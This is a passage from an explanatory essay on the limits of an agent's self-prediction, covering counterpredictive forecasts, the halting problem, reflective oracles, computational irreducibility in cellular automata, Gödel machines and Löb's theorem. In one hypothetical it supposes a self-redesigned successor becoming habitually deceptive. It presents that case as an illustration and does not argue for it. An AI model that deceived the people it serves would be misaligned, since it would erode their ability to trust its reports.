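The difference between text and state is less clear in an agent that learns all the time. Its most important contents, perhaps including its values, may be stored in learned parameters that change with every experience. Any copy of them would soon be slightly out of date but still good enough for most purposes, just as a doctor can usually work from yesterday's X-ray. An exact, current copy would be more important if the agent wanted to know what it was about to do.

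## Whether an agent can predict its own choices

Even an exact, current copy of an agent's program doesn't guarantee a correct forecast of what the agent will do. The forecast can fail if the agent reads it before acting.

### An agent that defies its forecast

Suppose an agent sits in front of a button. At noon a screen shows it a forecast, either "you will press" or "you won't press", and a minute later it acts. A circuit links the screen to the agent's arm and makes the arm stay still if the forecast is "you will press" and press the button if it is "you won't press".

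Both forecasts are wrong, and more knowledge or computing power wouldn't help the forecaster. Even if it had the agent's whole program, a diagram of the circuit and a century to calculate, it would find that the arm stays still if it shows "you will press" and moves if it shows "you won't press".

The forecaster could still make a correct forecast by hiding it from the agent. After showing the agent "you will press", it could write "the arm will stay still" and seal that in an envelope. So the action is perfectly predictable, and only a forecast that the agent reads in time to react has to fail.

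Giving the forecast as a percentage doesn't necessarily help either. The circuit might press the button whenever the forecast chance of pressing is below 50 percent, and do nothing otherwise. The actual chance of pressing is then 100 percent after any forecast below 50 percent and zero after any other forecast, so no percentage is right.

### The halting problem

Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem has the same structure. Suppose a program *H* could determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. You could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program *x* and uses *H* to check whether *x* stops when given its own text as input. *D* then loops forever if *H*'s output is "stops", and stops if *H*'s output is "runs forever".

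When *D* is given its own text, it runs forever if *H* outputs that *D* stops, and it stops if *H* outputs that *D* runs forever. *H* is wrong either way, so no program like *H* can exist.

Here *D* is like the agent and *H* is like the screen. Sealing the forecast in an envelope would not help, because *D* can run *H* and get the forecast itself. *H* could avoid error only by sometimes giving no answer. If the agent at the button tried to forecast its own choice by running a copy of itself, it would get no answer, because the copy would run another copy, and so on without end.

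### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers came to this problem through determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a physical machine can't fully predict its own future, even in classical physics. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) divides his case into three arguments. Two are about information, namely that a machine can't completely describe its own act of describing, and that it can't hold enough information about itself to predict accurately.

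Popper's other argument uses Gödel's theorems. He imagines asking a machine today whether it will be able to say tomorrow if the information it then holds is consistent. The consistency question is undecidable, so Popper concludes that today's question is too. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could respond to all such mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

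In 1960 the neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a prediction of a choice need not bind the person who makes it. He imagined a scientist who can observe your whole brain and works out whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Any change in what you believe also changes your brain.
2. The scientist bases the prediction on your brain as it is before you hear the prediction.
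3. If you came to believe the prediction, your brain would change, and the scientist's description of it would be out of date.
4. The scientist might allow for this and find a prediction that would come true if you believed it. But its accuracy would then depend on your believing it, so you wouldn't be making a mistake if you rejected it.
5. There is therefore no prediction of your choice that you would be right to accept and wrong to reject.

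MacKay concluded that the choice is "logically indeterminate" until you make it, and that you can therefore be free in a deterministic universe. Rummens and Cuypers object that he counts a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not you heard and believed it. By the ordinary standard, a sealed note predicting porridge is true if you have porridge, even if reading it would have made you choose prunes instead. This objection doesn't refute MacKay's narrower point that you couldn't have relied on the note while you were still choosing, because its truth depended on your not reading it.

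Rummens and Cuypers give a simpler version of the paradox. They call the forecast *P* and the action *A*, and assume that the forecaster has unlimited knowledge and computing power:

1. The universe is deterministic, so its earlier state fixes both *P* and *A*.
2. The forecaster is part of the universe and has to print *P* at a set time before *A*.
3. The agent reads *P*.
4. The agent does the opposite, so *A* = not-*P*.
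5. The forecast is correct only if *P* = *A*.

The last two premises require *P* to equal not-*P*, which is impossible. The set time in the second premise addresses an earlier objection that a fast enough forecaster could succeed by waiting until the agent had no time left to react.

An observer outside the universe avoids this problem, because the laws of nature fix *P* and *A*, and the observer can choose a separate forecast that matches *A*. For a forecaster inside the universe, the laws have already fixed both *P* and *A*, so a match between them is an extra condition that may not hold. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism guarantees predictability only from outside the universe.

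Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, agrees that determinism doesn't guarantee a perfect forecaster inside the universe, and gives two reasons. First, no part of the universe can know the state of the whole. However many facts a forecaster collects, something it doesn't know about could still affect the outcome, such as a signal from a distant star that hasn't arrived yet. Second, the forecast is one of the causes of the action, so the forecaster has to predict its own forecast, and each time it does, it has to change the forecast.

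Only Ismael's second reason explains the button case. The forecast on the screen would still be wrong if the agent and the forecaster were in a sealed room, where no signal from a distant star could affect the outcome.

### Two devices that try to know each other

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves a more general limit. He starts with the set of all histories the universe could have. An inference device is anything that someone can set up to address a question and that then gives a yes-or-no conclusion. In a history *u*, its setup is *X*(*u*) and its conclusion is *Y*(*u*), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no.

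A device infers a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "is Γ equal to γ?" In every history *u* with that setup, *Y*(*u*) must be 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ and −1 otherwise. The definition sets no conditions on time or computing power, so it covers memory and observation as well as prediction.

No device can infer its own conclusion, because it would have to correctly answer the question "is your conclusion no?" The device's answer is its conclusion, so both "yes" and "no" would be wrong.

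Two devices can't infer each other either, provided that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. If they could, device 1 would have a setup that guarantees *Y*₁ = *Y*₂, because it could answer the question "is device 2's conclusion yes?" Device 2 would have a setup that guarantees *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁, because it could answer the question "is device 1's conclusion no?" In a history with both setups, *Y*₁ would equal −*Y*₁, which is impossible.

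Brcic and Yampolskiy left open whether two processes inside one agent could each be aware of the other. Wolpert's theorem implies that the two can't both be infallible about each other if their setups are independent. Wolpert also defines a stronger kind of inference, in which one device can fix the other's setup and correctly infer the resulting conclusion. No two devices can do this to each other, even if their setups aren't independent. Neither result requires a device designed to defy the other.

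But infallibility is a demanding standard. Suppose each device has only the two questions above, and all four combinations of questions are equally common. Both devices can be right when they have the same question, and exactly one is right when their questions differ. Each device could therefore be right three times out of four.

Wolpert says that his limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want answers to particular questions, and for any one quantity some possible device can infer it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* that being part of the universe obviously constrains your predictions about it, but that spelling out the assumptions formally can be useful.

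### Deciding faster than predicting

The halting problem concerns programs that may run forever, but real decisions have deadlines. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) therefore considers programs that must answer yes or no within a time limit *T*, with silence counting as no. You can always predict such a program's answer by running it until the time is up. Lloyd asks whether there is a general method of prediction that is always at least as fast as the program.

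He shows with a diagonal argument that there isn't. All the programs that decide within the limit can be numbered and put in a table, with a row for each program and a column for each numbered problem. If some method could find any entry in the table within the limit, a new program could use it to look up entry *k* of row *k* and give the opposite answer to problem *k*. The new program would also decide within the limit, so it would have its own row. But its answer to the problem with the same number as that row would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

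Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free even if their decisions are completely determined, since in general they can't know what they will decide without working through the decision or doing something that takes just as long. He doesn't expect a thermostat to think it has free will, because it is too simple to model itself, but a phone's operating system might if someone programmed it to answer questions about its own decisions.

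The proof is weaker than this slogan. It shows only that any general method must take longer than the decision itself in some cases, not in all or even most. Lloyd gives a counterexample from his own life. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order. The chess program that keeps a log of its games can likewise use the log to predict its reply to a familiar opening.

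Lloyd also measures time in steps of computation, not in seconds. A computer that runs ten times as fast as an agent could simulate one of the agent's decisions and finish first. An agent that moved to faster hardware could simulate its former self in the same way, but it would have no speed advantage over its current self, which would also run on the faster hardware.

### Forecasts that stay correct when the agent reads them

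The agent at the button is an unusual case. If an agent always responds to the same forecast in the same way, there are only four ways it can respond to a forecast about a yes-or-no choice:

| Type of agent | After "you will press" | After "you won't press" | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses | Presses | Presses | "You will press" |
| Never presses | Doesn't press | Doesn't press | "You won't press" |
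| Follows the forecast | Presses | Doesn't press | Both |
| Defies the forecast | Doesn't press | Presses | Neither |

Most of the ways an agent can respond to a forecast of its own choice allow at least one correct forecast. With *n* options there are *n*ⁿ ways to respond, and (*n* − 1)ⁿ of them make every forecast wrong. That is a quarter of the total for two options, and the share rises towards about 37 percent as the number of options grows. The table therefore doesn't support Rummens and Cuypers, who treat the agent that follows its forecast as an exception and write that there will generally be no correct forecast when an action depends on the forecast. Real agents don't respond at random, but most have no reason to defy forecasts about themselves.

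In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public prediction can be correct even if people react to it. Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote without a published forecast, but loses half a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50, because some supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60 percent would be wrong, since the candidate would then get only 55, but a forecast of 56⅔ percent would be correct.

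A correct forecast of this kind exists if the result doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. Let *f*(*p*) be the candidate's percentage of the vote after a forecast of *p* percent. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* is 0 and at most 0 when *p* is 100. Since *f* has no jumps, the difference must be 0 for some *p* from 0 to 100. The argument doesn't apply to the button circuit because its response jumps at 50 percent. If the circuit instead pressed the button with a probability of 100 − *p* percent, a forecast of 50 percent would be correct.

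Some forecasts are true because the agent reads them. Ismael imagines asking a forecaster, "What answer are you about to display?" Any answer it displays will be correct. Ordinary decisions are a bit like this. If you decide to have porridge and stick to your decision, you know what you will eat without having calculated it. But if an agent with two options follows every forecast, either forecast would come true, and the agent can't tell from its own program which one it will get. Whoever controls the forecast it sees therefore controls what it does.

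### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute itself. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes oracles that answer questions about programs with access to the same oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program will produce a certain output with probability greater than *p*. The oracle returns yes if the probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may return a random answer.

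This resolves the case of the agent at the button. Suppose the agent asks whether it is more likely than not to press, then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle always answered yes, the agent would never press, and if it always answered no, the agent would always press, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle can be consistent only if it answers yes half the time. The agent then presses with a probability of exactly 50 percent, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

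The agent can therefore assign an accurate probability to its own action, but it still doesn't know whether it will press, because the oracle makes the agent's beliefs consistent by leaving the action uncertain.

The same idea helps agents that try to predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If each player simulates the other, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to what the others will actually do. The problem was to find a large set of strategies that still includes the players' best responses when they believe everyone's strategy comes from that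 set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to construct such a set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) expand and correct that work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their set includes every strategy a computer can carry out. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. This doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem, because the players learn accurate probabilities rather than guaranteed answers.

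Wyeth and colleagues also apply their method to Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that is unsure of its own strategy. It predicts its future actions much as it would predict someone else's, instead of planning them all, and chooses the best current action given those predictions. They prove that, with a reflective oracle, the strategies the agent considers possible for itself can include the one it actually follows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related oracle for agents that include themselves in their models of the universe.

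No one can build a reflective oracle that answers every question exactly. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate one with guesses that keep getting closer to the oracle's answers, but there is no general way to tell how close they are at a given moment. All the players also have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, but think it makes more sense for an agent predicting itself or for the parts of a single mind.

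### What the limit costs an agent that redesigns itself

The limit on forecasts that the agent will defy is permanent, but it wouldn't stop the agent at the button from redesigning itself, because the agent doesn't need to know whether it will press the button today. It can hold a complete description of its circuit and explain that it does the opposite of whatever the screen shows. If it wants to stop doing that, it can cut the wire, after checking that the version without the wire will ignore the screen.

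To redesign itself, an agent usually needs to know how the new version will behave in general, but not each choice it will make. A chess program can test an altered copy of itself by counting the copy's wins, without predicting its moves. An agent that wants an honest successor needs to know that the successor won't lie in a wide range of situations, but it doesn't have to predict each statement.

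Planning is harder when a plan depends on the agent's own later decisions. Suppose an agent wants to begin a year-long redesign, and the work will be wasted if it changes its mind after six months. It may be unable to calculate what it will decide, but it could rely less on predicting this by removing the option to cancel or by dividing the work into stages that are useful on their own.

The limit could do more harm in a contest with an agent of similar ability. A rival that can read or reproduce the agent's forecasts has a reason to defy them. Wolpert's theorem means that two such rivals can't both be infallible about each other. An agent might therefore benefit from keeping its forecasts secret or making some choices at random. It also couldn't be sure how its rivals would respond if it redesigned itself.

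A successor is usually easier to predict than a rival. It may inherit the agent's memory, including forecasts about itself, but the agent designs the successor and can avoid giving it a reason to defy them. The amount of calculation needed to foresee what the successor will do can still be a serious problem, even if the successor never reads the forecast.

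## Computational irreducibility and the cost of foreseeing one's own behaviour

For some processes, nobody can find the outcome much faster than by running them. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls this property computational irreducibility in *A New Kind of Science* (2002).

Wolfram thinks irreducible processes are common. He bases this on a conjecture, the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost any process that isn't obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other's. A brain or computer trying to predict such a process would then have no more powerful method for reaching the result sooner. If he is right, and if minds are such processes, a superintelligence could often find out what it will do only by doing it or by running a copy that does the same work.

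### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each one is an endless row of cells that are on or off. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns "on" or "off" to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

In Rule 90, a cell turns on if exactly one of its neighbours was on. Starting from a single "on" cell, the rule draws Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers on and the even numbers off. After *t* steps, the cell *i* places to the right of the centre is on exactly when *k* = (*t* + *i*)/2 is a whole number from 0 to *t* and the binomial coefficient C(*t*, *k*) is odd. At step 8 the coefficients are 1, 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 and 1. Only the first and last are odd, so only two cells are on, eight places either side of the centre.

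The coefficient is odd exactly when, in binary, *t* has a 1 everywhere that *k* has a 1, so you don't have to calculate it. Rule 90 is reducible, since finding a cell in row one million this way means comparing 20 pairs of digits, while running the rule takes about a trillion cell updates.

In Rule 30, a cell's new value is "on" if its left neighbour was on and both the cell and its right neighbour were off, or if the left neighbour was off and at least one of the other two was on. From a single "on" cell, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and nobody has found a formula for it. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about this column:

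1. Does it ever settle into a repeating pattern?
2. Are "on" and "off" equally common in the long run?
3. Does finding the *n*th cell always take at least about *n* steps of computation?

All three were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30* on the project website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. The most recent progress is on the first, where *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that the column never becomes permanently on or permanently off. The next case, whether the column could end up alternating between on and off, is unresolved.

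Even a "yes" to the third question would not show that Rule 30 is irreducible on an ordinary computer. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) points out that running the rule to row *n* takes about *n*² updates, so a method that took *n* steps would find the millionth cell about a million times faster. There is some evidence against the simplest shortcuts. The test for Rule 90 reads binary digits one at a time and stores almost nothing between them. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a method that reads the digits of *n* in this way, starting with the last, would need at least 8,191 memory states to generate Rule 30's centre column. This result does not rule out methods with more memory or other kinds of shortcut.

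### A stricter definition

Wolfram's original idea, that you can't reach step *n* of an irreducible process without going through all the earlier steps, is too strict if taken literally. A program could compute every row of an automaton with one cell deliberately wrong, then correct that cell at the end. It would count as a shortcut because it never produces the true earlier rows, even though it saves no time.

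*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) therefore allows for programs that follow approximately the same path. A program does this if it produces intermediate results *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on in order, and a fixed second program can turn each *rᵢ* into the true state *i* in *F*(*i*) steps. Let *T*(*n*) be the time the fastest step-by-step simulation takes to reach state *n*. The conversion must be fast enough that *F*(*n*) becomes negligible compared with *T*(*n*)/*n*, the simulation's average time per state, as *n* grows.

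A process is irreducible in this sense if every program that can find state *n*, for all *n*, follows approximately the same path as a simulation of the process. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can find state *n* of such a process faster than the simulation does. The same program has to work for all *n* because a program for a single *n* could just print the answer.

They treat it as an open question whether any of the 256 elementary rules lacks a shortcut. One candidate is Rule 110, which is universal, meaning that it can run any computer program given the right starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), count Rule 110 as proven irreducible for this reason. But universality shows only that some starting rows lead to hard computations, not that there is no shortcut from a single "on" cell.

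### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

Some computations provably have no large shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, a program can solve some yes-or-no problems in about *n*² log² *n* steps, where *n* is the length of the input, but no program can solve them in about *n*² steps.

The proof is a diagonal argument like Lloyd's. It uses a program that takes any other program, runs it on that program's own text for *n*² steps, and gives the opposite answer. The logarithmic factor allows for the extra work of simulating a program and counting its steps.

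This limit is permanent, but it applies to problems built to be hard. Rule 30 and most complicated natural processes are only conjectured to be irreducible, and nobody has proved that a mind is irreducible either.

The theorem also allows shortcuts that would matter in practice. Zwirn and Delahaye explain that a suitable machine can speed up a long computation by any constant factor, for example by handling more symbols at each step. An agent with enough resources might therefore foresee its behaviour a thousand times faster than it acts, previewing a year in about nine hours, and that behaviour could still count as irreducible.

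### Chaos, undecidability and randomness

Writers often treat irreducibility as the same thing as chaos, but chaos is a problem of inexact measurement. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors grow in proportion to *e*^(λ*t*), a forecast that starts with an error of ε stays within a tolerance of δ until roughly

*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

If errors double every day, measurements that are a thousand times better give you only about ten more days of accurate forecasts. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* to argue that even a superintelligence couldn't predict some things. Weather simulations, for instance, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Quantum mechanics also rules out perfect measurements.

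A digital agent can copy its own state exactly, so chaos wouldn't stop it from predicting a copy that receives exactly the same inputs. Irreducibility could still make the prediction slow. In Rule 90, by contrast, changing one cell at the start affects cells further and further away, much as in a chaotic system, yet there is a quick formula for the result. Chaos becomes a problem for self-prediction once the agent's decisions depend on inputs it can't foresee exactly, such as next month's weather.

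Undecidability is different from irreducibility. Extra time doesn't make the halting problem solvable, but you can always find the state of an irreducible automaton after a million steps by running it for a million steps. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld use the two terms interchangeably because they had no precise definition of irreducibility. This obscures a common situation for an agent with deadlines, in which it could answer a question, but not in time.

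Irreducible processes need not be random. Rule 30's centre column looks random, but a few lines of code will generate as much of it as you like, whereas a random sequence has no description much shorter than itself. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by how long the shortest program for each output takes to run. They rejected this because the answer to a yes-or-no question is a single bit. A tiny program can print that bit immediately, even when it is hard to find one method that gives the right bit every time.

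### Wolfram's account of machine learning

In a 2024 essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning? Some Minimal Models*, Wolfram applies irreducibility to trained neural networks. He simplifies small networks until they resemble elementary cellular automata, except that each cell at each step can follow either of two rules. To train one of these systems, he switches the rule for a random cell at a random step and keeps the change if the result is no worse. The systems learn simple tasks, such as producing a pattern that dies out after a chosen number of steps.

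The trained systems work, but Wolfram finds no mechanism in them he can put into words. He concludes that training builds a solution from pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together, rather than from understandable parts, as a builder might make a wall from irregular stones instead of bricks. If large networks are like this, there will generally be no explanation of how they work that people could follow.

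Wolfram's models show that training can succeed without producing an obvious mechanism. They may still have one, and so may other networks, as the small networks that do addition turned out to. His claim is also about explanations that people can follow, and a superintelligence might be able to follow one with a million parts.

Even if a network's behaviour is computationally irreducible, that wouldn't settle whether limits on self-understanding are permanent, because irreducibility concerns prediction. In Rule 30, the rule explains why any cell has the value it does, yet nobody has a quick way to predict the millionth one. The rule alone doesn't explain the large patterns, and explaining those is closer to what people want from an explanation of a network. But whether such an explanation exists is a separate question from how fast anyone can compute the network's output. Many trained networks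 also process each input in a fixed number of steps, so predicting one response by running a copy takes little computation. Irreducibility matters more over long runs, in which an agent acts, remembers the results and acts again.

### Irreducible agents and unknown horizons

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) argues that irreducibility is part of what makes something an agent. In his model, an autonomous agent has internal states that don't depend only on its current inputs, generates some of its own actions, and can read from and write to its environment. He argues that if such an agent can pursue arbitrary goals, it must be able to run any program, using its environment as memory. Some questions about its future are then undecidable, and he infers that some of its behaviour is irreducible.

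These assumptions are very strong. Real agents can't pursue every possible goal, and Azadi acknowledges that his framework often assumes unlimited resources. The undecidable questions also concern whether something will ever happen, so their undecidability doesn't rule out predicting what the agent will do by a given date.

His formal definition of irreducibility has a more basic problem. It requires the shortest program that produces a process's output from its input to be about as long, in bits, as the process's running time in steps. But the process is itself such a program, and its length stays the same however long it runs. A thousand-bit program that runs for a billion steps therefore can't meet the definition. So the paper doesn't establish that agents are irreducible, although some may be.

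In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that no agent can calculate its own prediction horizon (how far ahead it can predict) for every chaotic environment. To do so, it would have to establish that its forecasts stay accurate up to the horizon from every starting state, a problem he relates to the halting problem and Gödel's theorems. The argument is only a proof sketch, and it assumes that the agent calculates with finite precision.

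Even if the argument is right, it rules out only an exact method that works for every environment. Weather forecasters know roughly how far ahead they can predict because they compare old forecasts with what happened. An agent could do the same with forecasts of its own behaviour, as long as it didn't assume that its past accuracy would hold after a major redesign.

### Predicting the large scale without the details

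The main reply to Wolfram is that people seldom need to predict every detail. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office. Nobody can predict the path of any one molecule beyond a few collisions, but the temperature and pressure of the air are much easier to predict.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea on all 256 elementary automata. Their method, coarse-graining, replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that tracks only some large-scale features. They divide the row into blocks of *N* cells and use a function *P* to turn each block into a single symbol. They then look for a simpler automaton *B* that satisfies

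*P*(*A*ᴺ(*x*)) = *B*(*P*(*x*))

for every row *x*, where *A*ᴺ means running the original automaton for *N* steps. In words, simplifying the row and then running *B* for one step has to give the same result as running the original for *N* steps and then simplifying.

Rule 146 is a good example because its behaviour looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld use blocks of three cells, and count a block as black if all three cells are on and as white otherwise. Under Rule 146, three neighbouring cells can all be on only if those three cells and the one on either side were all on a step earlier. After three steps, a block is therefore black only if it and the blocks on either side were all black. This is Rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends until they disappear. That is easy to predict, even without knowing what the individual cells will do.

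The drawback is that seven of the eight possible kinds of block now look the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld call lost information relevant if it affects the automaton's long-term behaviour and irrelevant if it doesn't. Rule 128 discards some relevant information. Changing one white block of Rule 146 into another kind of white block can alter individual cells further and further away, but it never changes which blocks are black.

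Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions that swap left with right, "on" with "off", or both. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) later checked every coarse-graining from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They also found none for these 16 rules, and it is unknown whether larger blocks would work.

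The figure of 240 overstates how easy prediction is, because some coarse-grainings give very little information. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld regard as proven irreducible, and its one predictable coarse-graining within the elementary family relies on certain patterns, such as 01010, never reappearing once the automaton is running. They could also simplify Rule 110 using blocks of six cells, but this merged only two of the 64 possible blocks, which hardly reduces the work.

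Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 cell states that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed. Albert and Culik had left part of its rule unspecified, and when Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps suitably, they could reduce the automaton to four large-scale states that never change. So a system that can run any program can still have some easily predicted features, though the result doesn't guarantee that these will be the features anyone cares about.

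### What an agent can know about a redesigned self

An agent that can't foresee its successor's path may still know a bound, an average or an invariant (a quantity that never changes). People know such facts even about Rule 30. Condrey proves, for example, that if all the "on" cells in the starting row are within *w* places of the centre, the centre cell can keep its first value for at most *w* + 2 rows, counting the first.

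If you choose the starting row by tossing a fair coin for each cell, every later cell has exactly a 50 percent chance of being on, as *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) notes. The value of a cell after *t* steps depends on 2*t* + 1 starting cells, and flipping the leftmost of these always flips that value. Since the leftmost cell is equally likely to be on or off, the later cell is too.

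Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each "on" cell is a car. A car moves one place to the right if that place is empty and otherwise waits. Cars never appear or vanish, so if you count the cars on a circular road at the start, you know how many there will be after a million steps without knowing where any of them will be.

Knowledge of this kind is enough if the requirement on the successor depends only on features that the agent can predict. For example, an agent that wants its successor to stay within a fixed budget can put the limit in a part of the program that every payment must pass through and that learning can't change. It then doesn't need to predict individual purchases. The agent has an advantage over a physicist, who has to find the large-scale laws of a system that already exists, because it can design its successor to obey the laws it needs.

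An average is less useful if one rare event could be disastrous. A successor that makes one serious mistake in a million decisions may be acceptable as a translator, but not if it controls a dam and makes a million decisions a day. An average over many starting points may also be a poor guide to the one that matters. In Rule 30, for example, the 50 percent result holds for random starting rows, but nobody knows whether "on" and "off" are equally common in the centre column that grows from a single cell.

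Prediction is hardest when small details decide which of several very different futures the agent gets. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems can settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on how they start, so even their statistics are hard to predict. For example, a successor that learns from experience might become either honest or habitually deceptive, depending on its first few thousand conversations. The agent creating it might know exactly how each version would behave and still not know which one it was about to create. It could run many copies through simulated conversations and count how often each version appears, but it would learn only the odds, and only for conversations like the simulated ones.

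## Whether an agent can prove that a changed version of itself is better

A proof could rule out some failures completely, while tests give an agent only the odds that a successor will turn out well. This difference matters more as the number of changes grows. If each change carries a one-in-a-million risk of a serious mistake, an agent that makes a billion changes should expect about a thousand serious mistakes. To have a 99 percent chance of making none, it would have to reduce the risk per change to about one in 100 billion, and it is hard to see how testing alone could show that the risk was that low.

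### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the cost of each computation and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The axioms also define the machine's utility, which is typically the total reward *r* it can expect from the present time *t* until the end of its life at time *T*:

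*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher generates possible rewrites, together with attempted proofs about them.
2. It continues until it has a proof that carrying out a particular rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. The machine carries out that rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

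Under this rule, the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting, because a machine that keeps its current program also keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrites globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. If the axioms describe the environment incorrectly, a valid proof can still lead to a harmful change.

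The machine also has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, either because no proof follows from its axioms or because the proof is too long for it to find. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, who thinks humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt unproved improvements, including the neural networks behind today's language models, which nobody proved in advance would work.

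### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

If the new version will also make decisions by finding proofs, the old version needs to know whether it can trust those proofs.

Let *S* be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules that a computer can check) that is strong enough for arithmetic. The notation *S* ⊢ *A* means that *S* proves *A*. We can encode proofs as numbers, so "there is a proof of *A* in *S*" is a statement about numbers, written □*A*. *S* can therefore prove some facts about its own proofs.

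*S* is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency:

If *S* is consistent, then *S* ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1)

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general result:

If *S* ⊢ □*A* → *A*, then *S* ⊢ *A*

In words, *S* can prove "if *S* can prove *A*, then *A* is true" only when it can prove *A*. Gödel's theorem is the case where *A* is 0 = 1, because "if *S* can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is another way of stating that *S* is consistent.

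Löb's proof uses three facts about provability:

1. If *S* ⊢ *A*, then *S* ⊢ □*A*, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
2. *S* ⊢ □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*), because you can join a proof of *A* to a proof of *A* → *B*.
3. *S* ⊢ □*A* → □□*A*, because *S* can itself carry out the reasoning behind fact 1.

It also uses a self-referential sentence *L* that *S* can prove equivalent to □*L* → *A*. You can read *L* as "if this sentence is provable, then *A*". Suppose that *S* ⊢ □*A* → *A*. The argument then runs:

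1. *L* implies □*L* → *A*, so by facts 1 and 2, □*L* implies □□*L* → □*A*.
2. By fact 3, □*L* implies □□*L*, so □*L* implies □*A*.
3. By the supposition, □*A* implies *A*, so □*L* implies *A*.
4. That is equivalent to *L*, so *S* has proved *L*.
5. By fact 1, *S* also proves □*L*, and by step 3 it proves *A*.

The argument also works if □ means "the agent believes" instead of "*S* proves", as long as the same three facts hold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. These logics underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. For example, one common logic of belief includes the principle that an agent never believes a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, a logic that proves this principle also proves the contradiction. The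 paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

### Trusting a helper and trusting a successor

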